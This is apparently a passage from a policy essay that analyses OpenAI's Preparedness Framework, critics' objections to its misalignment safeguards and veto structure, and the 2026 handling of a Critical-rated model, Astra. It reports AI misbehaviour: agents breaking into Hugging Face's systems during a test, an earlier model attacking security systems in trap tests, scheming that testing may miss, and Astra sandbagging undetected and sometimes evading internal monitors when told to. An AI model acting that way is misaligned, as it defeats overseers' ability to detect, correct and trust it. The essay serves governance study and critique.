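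Mowshowitz and OpenAI disagree most sharply over safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI can argue that the model can't act alone, that its values hold up in new situations, or that it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. It can also argue that overseers would catch and stop the model, or that the model lacks access to the means of doing harm. One of these claims can be enough for a given danger, so OpenAI need not show that the model is aligned. Among the Tracked Categories, only High cybersecurity expressly requires such safeguards, and only for large-scale internal use. Mowshowitz asked why a model rated High in biology or self-improvement would not have to meet the same requirement.

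Mowshowitz conceded that nobody can really object to releasing a model that cannot cause severe harm under the conditions of its release, but he argued that OpenAI would not be able to establish this. In the worst case, where a model with High or Critical capabilities is actively undermining its safeguards, he thinks OpenAI should not try to establish it or consider release, even if release looks tactically safe, because the model is dangerous and misaligned. He considers AI control, the practice of containing a model that may be working against its developer, reasonable as an extra layer of protection but "madness" as the main plan.

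Stein-Perlman also found the misalignment safeguards inadequate, but he was less dismissive of containment. He thought oversight and restricted access could be good, though he expected OpenAI's assessments of them to be deeply flawed. The claims about values and instructions concerned him most, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would appear in testing. Mowshowitz responded to those claims with "I don't believe you". Since he also rejects containment as the main plan, his position leaves OpenAI almost no way to release a highly capable model that can act on its own until alignment research improves. OpenAI would have to give up a great deal, and he doesn't estimate how much.

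OpenAI applied its approach to Astra, judging that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of releasing a Critical model. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of safeguards have to deal with the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also set traps to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's behaviour, but Stein-Perlman said this kind of evidence cannot rule out scheming. OpenAI wrote that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment of our models as capabilities increase", which brings it closer to Mowshowitz's view of control.

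OpenAI designed those traps after some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. It believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach. But the agents were not running in a released product, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's internal monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring, but the earlier gap fits Mowshowitz's warning about defending only against the dangers a company has thought of.

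## Whether the framework binds OpenAI

Better thresholds and stronger safeguards only help if OpenAI applies them even when it would rather release a model. In both reviews, Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could make it do that. In August 2026 OpenAI had a model that might be Critical, the case version 2 treats most strictly, so what the company did can be compared with the rules.

### Four vetoes

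In 2023 Mowshowitz worried that the beta had no veto points, meaning people or bodies that could each block a release or further training alone. The board could reverse a decision, but only after Leadership had made it. OpenAI would also use the same process to decide whether to go ahead as to decide whether to stop, and he wanted going ahead to be harder. He wanted the Preparedness team, SAG, Leadership and the board all to have to sign off on a potentially risky release, or on training past a checkpoint. He also wanted each of them to have a "big red button" to halt everything in an emergency until there was time to think.

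Mowshowitz gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew. He wrote that the engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it, and that the people who made the decision were under political pressure.

Four vetoes could let one nervous group hold up everything. Mowshowitz answered that reasonable decisions would stay with Leadership and that people can disagree without using a veto, which assumes a fair amount of restraint. A bigger problem is that a veto is much weaker if its holder needs the chief executive's approval to keep the seat. Under version 2, OpenAI Leadership appoints SAG's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. Mowshowitz had also suggested putting some outsiders on the group, which might do more good than a formal veto for insiders.

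OpenAI adopted neither idea. It kept the clause under which Leadership can decide without SAG, explaining that SAG cannot "filibuster". The clause usefully lets the chief executive stop something dangerous without waiting for a committee, but it also covers approvals. Mowshowitz described this in 2025 as "It's Sam Altman's call. Full stop." Leadership also has the final say on changes to the framework, after a recommendation from SAG. Mowshowitz therefore expected that if the rules ever constrained leadership, it could change them and then ignore them. He was also concerned that version 2 appeared right before OpenAI released o3.

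In 2023 Mowshowitz thought it "very good" that the board could overrule a decision, because otherwise its only option would be to fire the chief executive. He pointed out that, in theory, whoever can overrule a decision is the one making it. But he wanted to know how OpenAI would keep the board informed and whether directors would feel able to use the power. By 2025 he had little faith in the board. It had fired Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, and Mowshowitz noted that Altman had not picked that board himself.

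### What version 2 guarantees

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, reached a similar conclusion using a more formal method. The method, taken from sociology, grades how strongly an object pushes people towards an action, from merely allowing it to demanding it with no way to avoid it. They found that version 2 requests tests for a small minority of known AI risks and demands none. The chief executive chooses who assesses the risks, sets the budget, and may reject any recommendation. They also objected that OpenAI can release models just below High with no extra safeguards, though the beta had allowed that too.

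Mowshowitz says version 2 demands nothing, partly because it is materially just a PDF file. By that test, a statute demands nothing either, so it is more useful to ask who can enforce the text. Mowshowitz also wrongly states that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that Altman was no longer on the committee and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, would chair it. The committee is therefore more independent than Mowshowitz suggests. But Mowshowitz's central point is right that the chief executive can override every safety recommendation he gets unless the board steps in.

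Version 2 does give other people some ways to scrutinize these decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and SAG's recommendation. They can also report suspected breaches, which OpenAI promises to investigate, correcting any it confirms. For major releases, the company publishes its results and its reasons, with any redactions it thinks necessary. It also brings in outside testers if it decides that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. Mowshowitz thought this left OpenAI plenty of ways out. He complained that it had recently been giving outsiders very little time, then shrugging off anything worrying they found. At most, these measures let people learn about a decision or complain about it, not stop it.

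Mowshowitz wrote that version 2 was "very clear that it does not commit OpenAI to anything", and he gave OpenAI credit for this because it was much better than making promises the company had no intention of keeping. He seems to overstate the document's clarity. OpenAI wrote in version 2 about building confidence "that we are meeting our commitments" and included a procedure for noncompliance, so a reader could easily take the framework for a set of binding rules.

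### If a rival releases something dangerous

In one situation version 2 expressly allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards. Suppose another company develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. The danger to the world has then already gone up, and OpenAI's own precautions can do less to bring it down. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its requirements for that capability area on three conditions:

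- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Mowshowitz mostly accepted this. He agreed that some precautions stop mattering if a rival has already done the damage, and he thought the public acknowledgement created a good incentive because OpenAI would in effect be announcing that another lab was behaving recklessly. He also wanted OpenAI to say what it was now doing that it had promised not to do, explain why, and name the lab. Because two companies could each claim to be the careful one, he suggested that OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's and that its protections should include all of the rival's and more, with a trusted third party checking.

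His main reservation was that the clause would be a convenient excuse, especially when the reckless company is well behind. Another company's release of a weak model with no safeguards does not make it safe to release a strong model with few. The third condition does little to address this because it compares safeguards but not capabilities. If every leading company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer could set the minimum safeguards for all of them.

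Rivals can also affect the outcome less conspicuously. Under version 2, when SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what other companies have released and how well they protected it. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement, so OpenAI could give weight to a rival's conduct in an ordinary release decision without announcing a change.

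### Astra and the duty to halt

Version 2 required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate, and asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed. He thought people were neglecting the Critical level because it seemed far off, but he was "not at all confident it is that far away".

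On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It tightened the security controls around its more capable models and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, but let the rest continue. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, although the framework used the word "halt".

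On 18 August OpenAI reported that some Astra training met the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs were still waiting. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, was on hold. The company also announced that it would revise the framework to take "a broader approach" that covered training and release together and better suited future models. It planned to involve outside organisations. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a concession that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

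The large run for future versions of Astra restarted on 28 August, after OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September the company rated Astra Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not give a specific release date. The company released the model two days later. A small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

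Whether OpenAI complied with version 2 depends on when its duty to halt began. The company wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice the duty began on 7 August, and OpenAI stopped only part of the work. OpenAI could argue that the duty began only with the formal rating on 1 September, but that argument is weak given its stated practice.

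OpenAI's better defence is that it had specified an adequate standard by the time it resumed the most important training. Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, so it could have had an internal one by 28 August. It is hard to believe that a complete standard existed on 7 August, because eleven days later the company was still describing requirements it had "defined and started implementing".

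There is no public standard for Critical safeguards like the one for High, which fills several pages of version 2. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said its Critical safeguards had to stop attackers from using the model to break into well-protected systems, and to catch the model quickly if it did something harmful on its own. But the company did not say how often the safeguards could fail and still count as adequate. It said a Critical rating required stronger safeguards during development and did not mention the duty to halt.

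On a strict reading, then, OpenAI probably broke its own rule for at least part of August. The expected update also did not arrive in time. OpenAI tested, rated and released Astra under version 2, and does not appear to have published a successor by early December 2026. OpenAI had only expected to update the framework, not promised to, but the delay meant it was still working out its rules for Critical models while training one.

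The framework still seems to have made a difference. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and Axios, in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), said this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face breach, and a company with no framework might have paused after that too. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI imposed them after checking Astra against a threshold it had written more than a year earlier.

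Outsiders can't tell whether Mowshowitz's vetoes would have changed anything. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient, but didn't report what SAG had recommended. It did disclose some unwelcome findings in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors. Six days later OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. These admissions are useful, but the card came out on release day, so no one outside could use it to challenge the decision beforehand.

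Mowshowitz agreed in September that Astra was Critical. He did not think OpenAI was irresponsible to release the model, but he did think it was irresponsible to present it as so well aligned. He was also unimpressed by the pauses. OpenAI had begun training a stronger internal model on 28 August, the same day it restarted the large run, and within days that model was producing major results in mathematics. He argued that if a week or so of training can put a company that far ahead, holding training back for a few weeks will not mean much. Events had also matched his 2025 reading of version 2, which was that OpenAI would add safeguards to a Critical model and release it rather than withhold it.

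### What the law adds

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own policy, but since 2026 the company has also had legal duties in this area. According to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect around the start of January 2026, with enforcement in the European Union due to start in early August. If those dates are right, both regimes applied by the time OpenAI released Astra.

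California law requires a developer to publish details of a model before deploying it, according to the website TensorFeed, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessment and of any role outside evaluators played. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who raise concerns about whether a company is following its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each penalty is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, although penalties for multiple violations can add up.

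OpenAI prepares a safety report for the European Union on each covered model and updates it if something seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. It must also review its legal framework at least once a year and, if it finds that it has not followed the framework, make and carry out a plan to correct this.

These duties apply mainly to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI names as its official framework under the California law and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's code of practice. Breaking a promise that appears only in version 2 therefore doesn't clearly breach either the law or the code.

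The duty to halt is one of those promises. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not require OpenAI to stop training a model that reaches its top cyber tier, the counterpart of Critical. OpenAI may approve further development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and must not deploy a model while it judges the risk unacceptable.

The legal document has firmer rules about revision. OpenAI must show material changes to the board's safety committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, and publish them with its reasons within 30 days. This is an improvement, since Mowshowitz had found version 2's change log incomplete, but the rules don't cover changes to the Preparedness Framework. The legal document also doesn't create the vetoes he wanted. It refers readers to Appendix B of version 2 for details of how OpenAI decides on releases, and that appendix contains the clause allowing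 Leadership to decide without SAG.
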